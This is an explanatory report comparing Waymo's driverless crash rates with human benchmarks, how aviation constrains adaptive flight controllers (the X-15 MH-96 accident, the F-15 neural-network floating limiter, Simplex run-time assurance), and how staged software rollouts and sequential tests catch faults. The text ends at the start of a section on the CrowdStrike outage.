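The main peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. For human drivers, they used state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. They counted crashes regardless of fault and sorted them into eleven types.

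Waymo had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a serious injury or death. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate of these collisions was 96 per cent lower for crashes with an injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 per cent lower for crashes with an airbag deployment (76 to 98). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly rarer. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

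Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Over that distance, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had three. That is 95 per cent fewer. Three is a small number, and the uncertainty in it alone makes any reduction from about 85 to 99 per cent plausible. Crashes with any injury and crashes with an airbag deployment were both 82 per cent rarer. The injury crashes break down as follows:

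| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
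| Other listed types | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, suggests why. It found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. A driverless car has less control over whether another vehicle hits it from behind.

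### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo's researchers chose the methods, and the company benefits from the result. Waymo responds that its researchers published in peer-reviewed journals, that the crash reports are public, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The company also publishes corrections. Its release notes (Waymo, 2025) list eight injury crashes that an earlier download had wrongly marked as injury-free, although the published rates had counted them correctly.

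The IIHS study is a better answer because Teoh and colleagues built their own comparison. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They started with 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and events that didn't qualify, such as scrapes in car parks, they had 736 crashes and judged 159 of them possibly serious enough to report. Waymo cars without a driver were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. Their rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas, and their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The study still depended on Waymo's own crash descriptions and mileage figures.

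Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes. The smaller advantage in San Francisco may partly reflect incomplete data on human drivers, since California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, according to Waymo's release notes.

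For injury crashes in San Francisco, the choice of benchmark makes a large difference. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, Waymo's figure would be about 4.6, still more than three times the other estimate. Geography probably explains much of the rest. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and crowded districts tend to have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and they acknowledge that it doesn't match Waymo's territory. Waymo's approach is reasonable, but its exact percentages depend heavily on how it adjusts the benchmark. It has fewer injury crashes than human drivers by either benchmark, and its rate in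 San Francisco was 76 per cent below even the lower one.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Waymo answers that this comparison measures how its service changes the current level of danger on the road. It uses the attentive-driver model before release instead, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. This fairly describes what the crash data can measure, but it does not answer the British question. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a driverless car is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers do.

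Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and 81 per cent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when someone was inside. Some of the fall in injuries is therefore due to empty cars, but probably not most of it. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed have fallen about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

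The comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to analyse them separately. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The record is therefore good evidence about more driving on similar streets, but weak evidence about driving through a Chicago winter. A crash rate can also miss dangerous driving. In 2025, for example, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly drove past stopped school buses without hitting a child.

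### Deaths and old software

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles studied, and it had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

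Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to about six, so the record may soon be long enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Six may be too high for a fair comparison, though, because Waymo's crashes happen mostly on slower streets than human drivers' crashes do. The record also now includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

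Waymo points to simulations in which its software replaced one of the drivers in real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but they can't reveal new kinds that driverless cars might cause.

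Waymo used many different software versions to drive those 271 million miles. It defends combining them by arguing that researchers routinely pool data from different versions of a safety technology, and even from different manufacturers, and that its recent miles greatly outnumber the old ones. The second point is correct, since Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and drove the rest, more than a third of the total, in the next six months. But even six months can include several updates, and splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

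The pooled record is better evidence about Waymo's process for approving software than about any one version. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Waymo's injury crash rate was 80 per cent below the human benchmark at 7.1 million miles. After almost forty times as many miles, it is now 82 per cent below, although Waymo changed some of its methods in between. An approval process that often let through bad updates would probably not have produced such a steady result. In Zhao and colleagues' calculation, the value of old miles depended on how sure the assessor was that an update had made nothing worse, and this history somewhat supports that belief. It doesn't rule out a single bad update, which could do harm for weeks before the pooled rate moved noticeably.

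### Companies that publish less

Tesla has published much less. It began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began running some cars without one. It releases crash figures for the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars, but a human supervises that system, so the figures have the same weakness as a safety driver's record. Tesla must report crashes to NHTSA, but in 2025 it marked the written descriptions as confidential, so outsiders can't sort the crashes as Teoh and colleagues did.

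The larger gap is in mileage, which companies do not have to report to NHTSA. Ten crashes would be a good record over 50 million miles but a terrible one over 50,000. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often other companies' cars crash.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports. But a company whose cars crash ten times as often as another's could have the same mix. Mandatory mileage reporting makes it possible to compare crash rates. California collected mileage from companies running driverless pilots, and Chen and Shladover used it to show that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's did. Teoh and colleagues want a national rule requiring every company to report its miles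 by month and location, with driverless miles listed separately from supervised ones.

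## How does aviation allow a controller that learns in flight?

A self-driving car's software stays the same between updates, so its developer can test each version before releasing it. An adaptive flight controller changes its own behaviour in flight, and by landing it may have settings that nobody has tested. Civil regulators do not yet accept such controllers in certified aircraft, but test pilots have flown them since the 1950s. NASA's engineers found ways to limit what a learning controller can do even when they have not proved that it will behave correctly.

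### What the controller adjusts

A flight controller compares the motion the pilot wants with the motion the sensors measure, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Its gain sets how far a surface moves for a given error. The aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is too low, and oscillates if it is too high because each correction overshoots. The right gain depends on speed and air density, because a surface movement that has almost no effect in thin air can jerk the aircraft violently in dense air at high speed.

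In most aircraft, the controller looks up its gains in a table prepared in advance, a technique called gain scheduling. Rushby notes in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that an aircraft often needs as many as 30 sets of gains, and that engineers must certify each set and manage the transitions between them. A table also works only for conditions that engineers can list. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that a control surface may jam at any angle or lose any part of its area, so a table covering all possible damage would need infinitely many entries.

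An adaptive controller works out its settings in flight. Some designs estimate how the aircraft is responding and use the estimate to recalculate the controller's gains. In others, the basic controller stays unchanged and a learning algorithm adds corrections to its commands.

Both kinds learn from errors, which makes them hard to tune. When the aircraft is flying well, the error is close to zero and the algorithm has little to learn from except sensor noise. Engineers can add small deliberate disturbances, which make the flight less smooth, or turn learning off while the error is small. They must also choose how fast the controller learns. A pilot with a jammed control surface needs help quickly, but Jacklin reports that fast learning often makes the controller oscillate, and that engineers can usually find a good balance only in detailed simulations.

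### The loss of the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air, and glide back to land about 12 minutes after release. The third X-15 had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, built by Minneapolis-Honeywell. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the controller in detail.

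The MH-96 converted the pilot's stick movement into the pitch or roll rate that a well-behaved aircraft would have, then drove the X-15 towards that rate. A higher gain made the aircraft follow more closely, so the MH-96 raised its gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, the first sign of instability. Engineers call the gain at that point the critical gain. A circuit measured the oscillation and lowered the gain whenever the oscillation exceeded a preset size. This method needed no measurement of speed or altitude and no accurate model of the aircraft.

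The MH-96 adaptive controller worked well in many respects. In a simulator, pilots could use it to fly the X-15 even after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that nobody could control the aircraft without it. Pilots also preferred it to the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

But most of the time the gain was not at its critical value. It rose to its maximum in thin air, and during re-entry it stayed too high for a while because slack in the mechanical linkages delayed the oscillation that should have brought it down. At other times the circuit treated signals from the pilot's stick movements, turbulence or electrical noise as oscillation and lowered the gain when it should not have.

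Large commands caused a more dangerous error. They could push the electrical signal to its limit, where the circuit could no longer detect the small oscillation, so the gain kept rising past the critical value. The oscillation grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators could drive them, and then sustained itself. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so if pitch control took all the available movement, none was left for roll. This briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

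The same problem arose on the aircraft's last flight, on 15 November 1967, with Major Michael Adams as pilot. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline. One minute after release, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported that warning lights for his computer and instruments had come on, but ground control kept telling him the flight was going well. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of travel, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. At 10:34:30 it came out of the spin into a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate and drove the control surfaces back and forth at 26 degrees per second, their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

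According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only aerospace accident up to then to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Later analyses agree that the MH-96 oscillated in the final dive, but they differ on how much it contributed to the accident.

NASA's 1971 report concludes that the oscillation left no effective control to damp the motions that remained after the spin, and that these motions overloaded the structure. Barshi and colleagues instead attribute the damaging loads to the rapid movements of the control surfaces. In both accounts, the MH-96 prevented recovery after the spin had ended.

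Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, also blame the MH-96 for the loss of control before the spin. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of its controller, and modelled the electrical fault as one tail surface losing 80 per cent of its effectiveness. The simulated X-15 drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft recovered and completed the flight. The new controller calculates how much of the error comes from surfaces having reached their limits and does not learn from that part, so large commands should not make it learn the wrong adjustments, as they did with the MH-96.

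The simulation by Dydek and colleagues is good evidence that later designs have fixed a real weakness, but weaker evidence about what started the spin. They had no flight recordings from the accident. They assumed the 80 per cent loss as a possible effect of the electrical fault, and some of the reported events did not occur in the simulation.

Barshi and colleagues blame the spin mostly on factors other than the MH-96. Nobody had tested the experiment under flight conditions before fitting it to the aircraft, and ground control did not abort the mission when the malfunctions appeared. The main attitude instrument had two display modes, and Adams seems to have mistaken one for the other. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate at high gain as a contributing factor. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) presents a related analysis based on reconstructed flight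 data, which makes its account of the early part of the flight the more convincing one.

Adams was supposed to turn off the MH-96 when he switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air. Barshi and colleagues find that he apparently forgot, and that turning it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. The safeguard depended on the pilot remembering this step while he was dealing with several malfunctions.

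### Limiting a neural network on an F-15

Burken and Larson (2009) report in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that interest in adaptive control declined after the X-15 accident. They worked on a later NASA programme, the F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System, which tested whether a neural network could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. The team used software to imitate failures on an undamaged aircraft, for example by locking one half of the horizontal tail in place.

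Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe the design. Conventional control laws ran on four redundant computers. The neural network ran on a separate single computer and added a correction to the roll, pitch and yaw commands. Each correction was a weighted sum,

correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

where the b terms came from sensor readings and control commands, and the w terms were weights that the network adjusted in flight. The larger the error in the aircraft's response, the faster the weights changed. Another term in the learning rule kept them from growing too large.

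A mathematical proof showed that the errors and weights in this kind of network stay within bounds, but Burken and Larson report that the team's attempts to verify the system with stability proofs were inconclusive. A fault in the single computer could also produce a wrong command even if the learning rule was sound. The team therefore assumed that the network could command a sudden, sustained movement of a control surface, known as a hardover, at any time, and set out to make such a failure survivable. The pilot would accept a jolt of no more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways when the network disconnected (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity), and the loads on the aircraft could not exceed 80 per cent of the design limit.

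The first safeguard was a fixed flight envelope. The network could operate only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and between Mach 0.55 and 0.95, with further limits on the aircraft's angles, rates of rotation and accelerations. If any measurement went outside its range, the aircraft automatically returned to the conventional control laws.

The monitor was too slow to protect against a hardover. In a test of a runaway pitch command, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the sideways acceleration never reached the monitor's limit, so the network stayed connected, but the team still judged the aircraft's response unacceptable. Lowering the acceleration limit to 2 g would have disconnected the network during ordinary manoeuvres, because the test programme included 4 g turns.

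The team's solution was to monitor the network's commands as well as the aircraft's motion. A new component, called a floating limiter, placed a moving window around each command:

1. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed, so the network could make quick corrections.
2. The window kept trying to centre itself on the command, but could drift only slowly.
3. If the command kept going in one direction, it reached the edge of the window. From then on it could change only as fast as the window drifted.
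4. At that moment the limiter started a timer and signalled the network to stop learning.
5. If the command was still at the edge when the timer ran out, the aircraft returned to the conventional control laws, with a one-second fade to soften the change.

Suppose the window allows a command to move 50 units from its present value and drifts by one unit per second. If a faulty network suddenly commands a change of 300 units, the limiter lets through only 50. If the timer runs for a tenth of a second, the command rises by only another tenth of a unit before the network is cut off. A healthy network that moves its command up and down by 30 units never reaches the edge of the window.

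The pitch timer ran for a tenth of a second. The limiter checked the commands 80 times a second, so a command had to stay at the edge for about eight checks. The roll and yaw timers ran for a quarter of a second. The team also set an outer limit on each command, and crossing it disconnected the network.

The stop-learning signal prevents a problem much like the one in the X-15. While the limiter holds back a command, the aircraft does not respond as the network's calculations require, so the error persists. If the network kept learning from that error, it would command more and more movement.

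The floating limiter reduced the peak caused by the runaway pitch command from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g. In another simulated case, which combined a hardover with the failure of a canard (a small surface ahead of the wing), it reduced the peak from 11 g to about 2.5 g. Without the limiter, the load on the forward fuselage was more than twice the design limit. The team simulated a hardover at half-second intervals throughout each manoeuvre, which meant 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. If a run exceeded the 80 per cent load limit, they did not fly that test unless further analysis cleared it.

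The evidence that the limiter protects the aircraft therefore comes from simulation. Larson and colleagues compared the simulator with a real flight in which software had locked part of the tail, and the simulated motions matched the aircraft's well.

The protection made the network less useful. Burken and Larson report that the floating limiter disconnected it 14 times. In some simulations of the largest failures, this happened almost as soon as the network engaged. The pilot also had to avoid pulling the stick back too quickly. A narrow window catches faults sooner but interrupts a working network more often.

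The team eased this conflict by changing the limiter's settings during the test. The window drifted very slowly before a failure, faster for a few seconds after one, and then at a third rate once the aircraft had settled. They could choose these rates separately for each type and size of failure because they had selected the failures themselves. In a real emergency, the limiter would need a way to identify the damage before it could switch to suitable settings.

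### Simplex and run-time assurance

The F-15 is an example of the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed. An untrusted controller normally operates the system, and a monitor uses a switching rule to determine when to hand control to a fallback controller. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback. They call this run-time assurance because part of the safety argument depends on checks made while the system is running.

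In Rushby's version, the monitor tracks a Lyapunov function, a number that falls as the system settles, much as a ball loses energy as it rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The monitor must switch to the fallback controller while the number is still low enough for that controller to bring the aircraft back to steady flight.

Engineers then have to prove that the monitor will always switch early enough for the fallback to recover, whatever the learning controller does first, rather than prove that the learning controller is correct. If detection and switching take d seconds, the monitor must switch if the aircraft could reach a state within the next d seconds from which the fallback could not recover.

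Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second and its fallback controller can slow the descent by 20 metres per second every second. The aircraft needs 250 metres to level off. A half-second delay before switching to the fallback adds 50 metres, for a total of 300. But during that half-second the faulty controller might steepen the dive. If it increases the descent rate as quickly as the fallback can reduce it, the aircraft reaches 110 metres per second and needs about 355 metres, so a monitor that switched at 300 metres would be too late.

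The calculation also depends on the aircraft's condition. If damage halves the fallback's ability to pull up, the distance rises to about 660 metres. Engineers could make the system always switch at 660 metres, but the fallback would then take over from the learning controller in many situations where a healthy aircraft was in no danger. For a real aircraft, they must repeat this analysis for combinations of speed, attitude, rotation and many other quantities, using a model that may be wrong about some of them.

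The monitor also needs reliable information. The X-15's electrical fault disrupted its instruments as well as its controls, and a monitor reading the same faulty data could have switched at the wrong time or not at all. On the F-15, all the monitor's inputs were redundant except the neural network's command and the measurement of sideslip, the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side.

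A monitor designed for sudden failures can miss gradual ones. The floating limiter would not react to a wrong command that grew more slowly than the limiter's window drifted. The outer command limit or the flight envelope would have to catch that error, possibly after the aircraft had begun to respond badly.

### Can the fallback save a damaged aircraft?

Rushby doubts that this design can save a damaged aircraft, which was the F-15 team's main goal. To certify a conventional controller, engineers show that it is stable on a model of the aircraft, with some margin for error. An adaptive controller, however, learns part of its model in flight. Rushby thinks better control theory could overcome that difficulty, but under the DO-178 guidance, software should also be a fixed, predictable implementation of its design.

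Damage makes the problem harder because any certification rests on assumptions about the aircraft. Engineers would have to state which damage the controller can handle, which Rushby considers almost impossible to do usefully. For instance, part of a wing surface might break off cleanly or stay attached and flap. He concludes that engineers may as well assume an undamaged aircraft.

A designer might use a conventional controller for normal flight and an adaptive one after damage. Rushby thinks that nobody could certify an automatic switch between them and that pilots would never use a manual one. Simplex doesn't remove this problem, because its fallback controller's guarantee applies to a healthy aircraft. After serious damage, the guardrail might keep returning control to a controller that can no longer fly the aircraft. Engineers would then have to certify a way of deciding when to remove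 the guardrail.

The main counterargument is that a damaged aircraft may be lost anyway, so an uncertain rescue is better than none. Burken and Larson describe such accidents as survivable and argue that an adaptive system could reduce the skill and luck that survival requires. This argument is strong once a conventional controller really cannot fly the aircraft. But Jacklin points out that a controller that can change rapidly after damage could also make a healthy aircraft impossible to fly if its software malfunctioned. Serious damage is rare, so false alarms could kill more people than the system saved, even if the chance of one on each ordinary flight were small.

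Better proofs have narrowed the disagreement but not settled it. Dydek and colleagues designed their modern X-15 controller to remain stable even when control surfaces lose effectiveness or reach their limits. Their proof models damage as reduced control effectiveness, and it does not cover every way an aircraft can break. Rushby also questions how often adaptive control is the right remedy. He would rather have responded to the Sioux City DC-10's loss of all its hydraulics, and to the crash of a 737 near Pittsburgh with a jammed rudder, by building better aircraft.

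He sees a stronger case for Simplex in routine flight. An adaptive controller could trim the aircraft more efficiently and replace much of the gain scheduling, while a simple conventional controller stood by as a fallback. Since the fallback would only have to be safe, it could use fewer sets of gains and cost less to certify. The learning controller would never have to work in conditions the fallback could not handle.

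### What regulators accept now

Regulators already accept gain scheduling, but Jacklin wrote in 2008 that the FAA had not certified any truly adaptive flight control system for civilian airspace. He found that most certification guidance was no harder to follow for adaptive software than for other software. The difficult parts were writing requirements, specifying performance and choosing tests. With no earlier approval to refer to, applicants and officials also had little basis for judging how much evidence was enough.

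Orr and VanZwieten describe a similar obstacle in spaceflight. They reworked an adaptive gain method like the X-15's for launch vehicles, but write that strict certification makes many other adaptive methods infeasible for high-risk aerospace systems.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap leaves systems that keep learning in operation, as opposed to those trained beforehand, to longer-term research. EASA, the European regulator, published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened it for three months of comment, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article about the proposal, EASA says it does not currently permit continuous learning during operations in certified environments. Developers must train a model offline, introduce each new version through a controlled, documented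 change, and monitor the model in service for declining performance.

The disadvantage is that if the aircraft is damaged in flight, such a system can only apply what it learned before that flight.

EASA's first proposal sets general requirements for AI in aviation, and a second is meant to connect them to the existing rules for each part of the industry. The second had not appeared on EASA's public consultation list by early December 2026, but EASA sometimes consults only selected experts and member states, so work on it may be further along than the list shows. In June the agency published a draft of its next guidance document, *AI Concept Paper – Proposed Issue 03*, which it describes as support for future rulemaking (EASA, 2026). In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific parts of aviation.

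## What does releasing a change to a few users first catch?

Releasing a change to a few users first is good at catching failures that are common and appear quickly, but it misses most rare ones. LinkedIn, the professional network, runs more than 5,000 experiments a year on changes to its service. Its engineers give each change to a small share of users, compare them with users who still have the old version, and widen the release if nothing important has got worse. This staged rollout gives no protection when a company sends a change to everyone at once, as CrowdStrike did in July 2024 with an update that crashed millions of Windows computers.

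### Rings and control groups

Microsoft divides a product's users into groups called rings and releases each change to one ring at a time. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical arrangement, in which the first ring is called "dogfood", after the saying that a company should eat its own dog food.

| Ring | Users | Usual length | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|---|
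| Dogfood | Up to several hundred developers and employee volunteers | Days to a week | The feature works, and no serious fault worsens a guardrail metric by more than about 10 per cent |
| Internal | Hundreds to thousands of employees | Up to a week | The same limit on guardrail metrics, and no fall in use of the product |
| Insiders | Tens to hundreds of thousands of outside volunteers | 2 to 4 weeks | The feature does what it was meant to do, and nothing else gets worse |
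| Production | Hundreds of thousands to millions of ordinary users | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | The gains outweigh any losses |

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse if a change is to be released more widely. Crash rates and loading times are common examples. Engineers also track success metrics, such as whether people keep using the product, and local metrics that apply only to the new feature.

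In older staged rollouts, engineers compared a ring's crash rate before and after the change. But crash rates also vary with the day of the week, holidays and other releases, so Xia and colleagues report that engineers can reliably detect only changes of 10 per cent or more this way. Microsoft now runs an experiment inside each ring, giving the new version to some users at random and keeping the rest on the old one. A holiday affects both groups equally, so any difference between them comes from the change or from chance. In the production ring, engineers can usually detect differences as small as half a per cent.

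Before reading the results, engineers check that the groups using the old and new versions are the expected sizes. Suppose they assign users at random, with an equal chance of getting either version, but receive data from 51,000 users on the old version and only 49,000 on the new one. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap. The new version may sometimes crash before it can send any data, which would make its recorded crash rate too low.

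Xia and colleagues examined several months of Microsoft Office rollouts in 2018. In the two employee rings, 35 per cent of rollouts significantly changed a guardrail metric, and 79 per cent of those changes were detectable within three days. In the two later rings, about 30 per cent of rollouts still changed a guardrail metric. The employee rings had therefore missed many effects, most of them smaller than 10 per cent. These figures include improvements and some false alarms, so they can't be used to work out what share of harmful changes the rings caught.

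Engineers at Microsoft can set a rollout to shut down automatically if a key metric gets dramatically worse, so they don't have to watch every rollout themselves. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes a similar process for Azure, the company's cloud computing service, in which falling health metrics trigger alerts and automatic action.

### How fast to widen a release

LinkedIn uses random shares of its users, typically 1, 5, 10, 25 and then 50 per cent. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, give a formula for deciding when the next step is safe enough:

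risk = size of the effect × share of traffic affected × share of users who will get the change.

Suppose a new feature reduces page views by 4 per cent on the half of LinkedIn's traffic that it affects. If 25 per cent of users get the feature, total page views fall by 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.5 per cent. If 50 per cent get it, they fall by 1 per cent. The people responsible for each metric decide how much loss they would accept for a day. If their limit is 0.5 per cent, the feature can go to at most 25 per cent of users. LinkedIn also sets minimum values for the share of traffic affected and the share of users who get the feature, so that a feature that seriously harms a small group still counts as risky.

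Xu and colleagues found that engineers often kept a change at a small stage for too long, believing this was cautious. A change that reduces revenue by 1 per cent loses more money if 10 per cent of users have it for two weeks than if 50 per cent have it for two days, because the total exposure is greater. The longer test is also too small to detect the loss, which the shorter test can detect. This reasoning suits small losses that a company can afford. But if a change might injure someone, a small first stage limits how many people it could injure before engineers know anything about it.

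Xu and colleagues tested their method by replaying 484 past experiments, using data from the 50 per cent stage to simulate the smaller stages. The method stopped 29 per cent of the experiments before they reached half of users, though nearly half of those had already reached the 25 per cent stage. The rest would have reached the 50 per cent stage in about half the time they actually took. As in the Microsoft study, nobody established how many of the stopped changes were harmful. The formula also treats a large improvement as a risk, because an unexpected improvement sometimes turns out to be a problem.

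### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Engineers want to stop a bad release as soon as possible, so they are tempted to check the results repeatedly. With an ordinary significance test, they calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they see, and usually raise an alarm if that probability is below 5 per cent. If the two versions are identical, a single check at this threshold has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

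Each further check raises the chance of a false alarm. The measured difference between two identical groups fluctuates as data arrive, and an engineer who stops the first time it looks significant will often stop at a random peak. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent, and with ten it is about 19 per cent. If the checks never stop, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

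Developers at Netflix had been repeating tests designed for a single use. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) shows how often this can cause false alarms. In 100 simulations, both groups were identical and the tests were repeated after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 in each group. Two standard tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations, while a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking, gave none.

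One way to build a sequential test is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among all the checks that could ever take place. If the total is α, the test allows check number n a chance of

6α / (π²n²).

With α at 5 per cent, the first check gets about 3 per cent, the second 0.76 per cent and the third 0.34 per cent. However many checks engineers run, these amounts never add up to more than 5 per cent, and the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed their sum. They can therefore check after every session and stop whenever they like.

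The disadvantage is that the test needs stronger evidence at each check. Netflix uses a more efficient formula, but after 1,000 observations its margin of uncertainty is still about twice that of an ordinary test used once. Matching the ordinary test's precision takes about four times as much data. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a way to recover some of the lost precision by adjusting for differences between devices, and reports that this shortened a test on streaming data.

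Large faults still show up very quickly. Netflix uses the sequential test on canary releases, which go to a small group of users first. In one release, the test took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several devices. In another, it took 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Detection was fast because many people press play every second, and it takes much longer for a rarely used device.

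Netflix also compares the full range of waiting times in the two groups, because a change might leave the average the same while making a few people wait much longer. Those people often have slow connections and are already close to giving up on the service.

LinkedIn's sequential test has three possible outcomes: expand the release, stop it or wait for more data. Xu and colleagues chose limits that allow up to a 20 per cent chance of wrongly expanding a release that is too risky, but only a 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping one that is safe enough. If the test is still undecided on the seventh day, they recommend expanding. They accept this risk because LinkedIn has other ways to find bad changes quickly. For a system that could kill someone, the stricter limit would have to be on wrongly expanding a release, and an undecided test would be a reason to wait.

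### Rare faults

Even a test of ideal design needs enough sessions. Xia and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number needed in each group:

n = 16σ² / (Δμ)²,

where μ is the normal value of the metric, σ² is its variance and Δ is the proportional change that engineers want to detect. With this many sessions, they have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a change with a single ordinary test.

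Suppose a fault affects 0.1 per cent of sessions, and a new version makes it 10 per cent more common. Then μ is 0.001, σ² is very nearly 0.001 and Δ is 0.1, so each group needs about 1.6 million sessions. The old version would produce about 1,600 faults and the new one about 1,760. Chance typically moves the difference by about 58, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 160. With a tenth as many sessions, the counts would be about 160 and 176, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. To detect a 1 per cent rise in the same fault, engineers would need 160 million sessions in each group.

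Very rare harms may not occur during a stage. If a change seriously harms someone in one session in ten million, a stage of one million sessions has a 9.5 per cent chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of including at least one case. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need 30 million sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

Comparing the groups would also not reveal a single case, because one case against none is not a statistically significant difference. Engineers would learn of it only if someone reported it and the engineers traced the report to the change.

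### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

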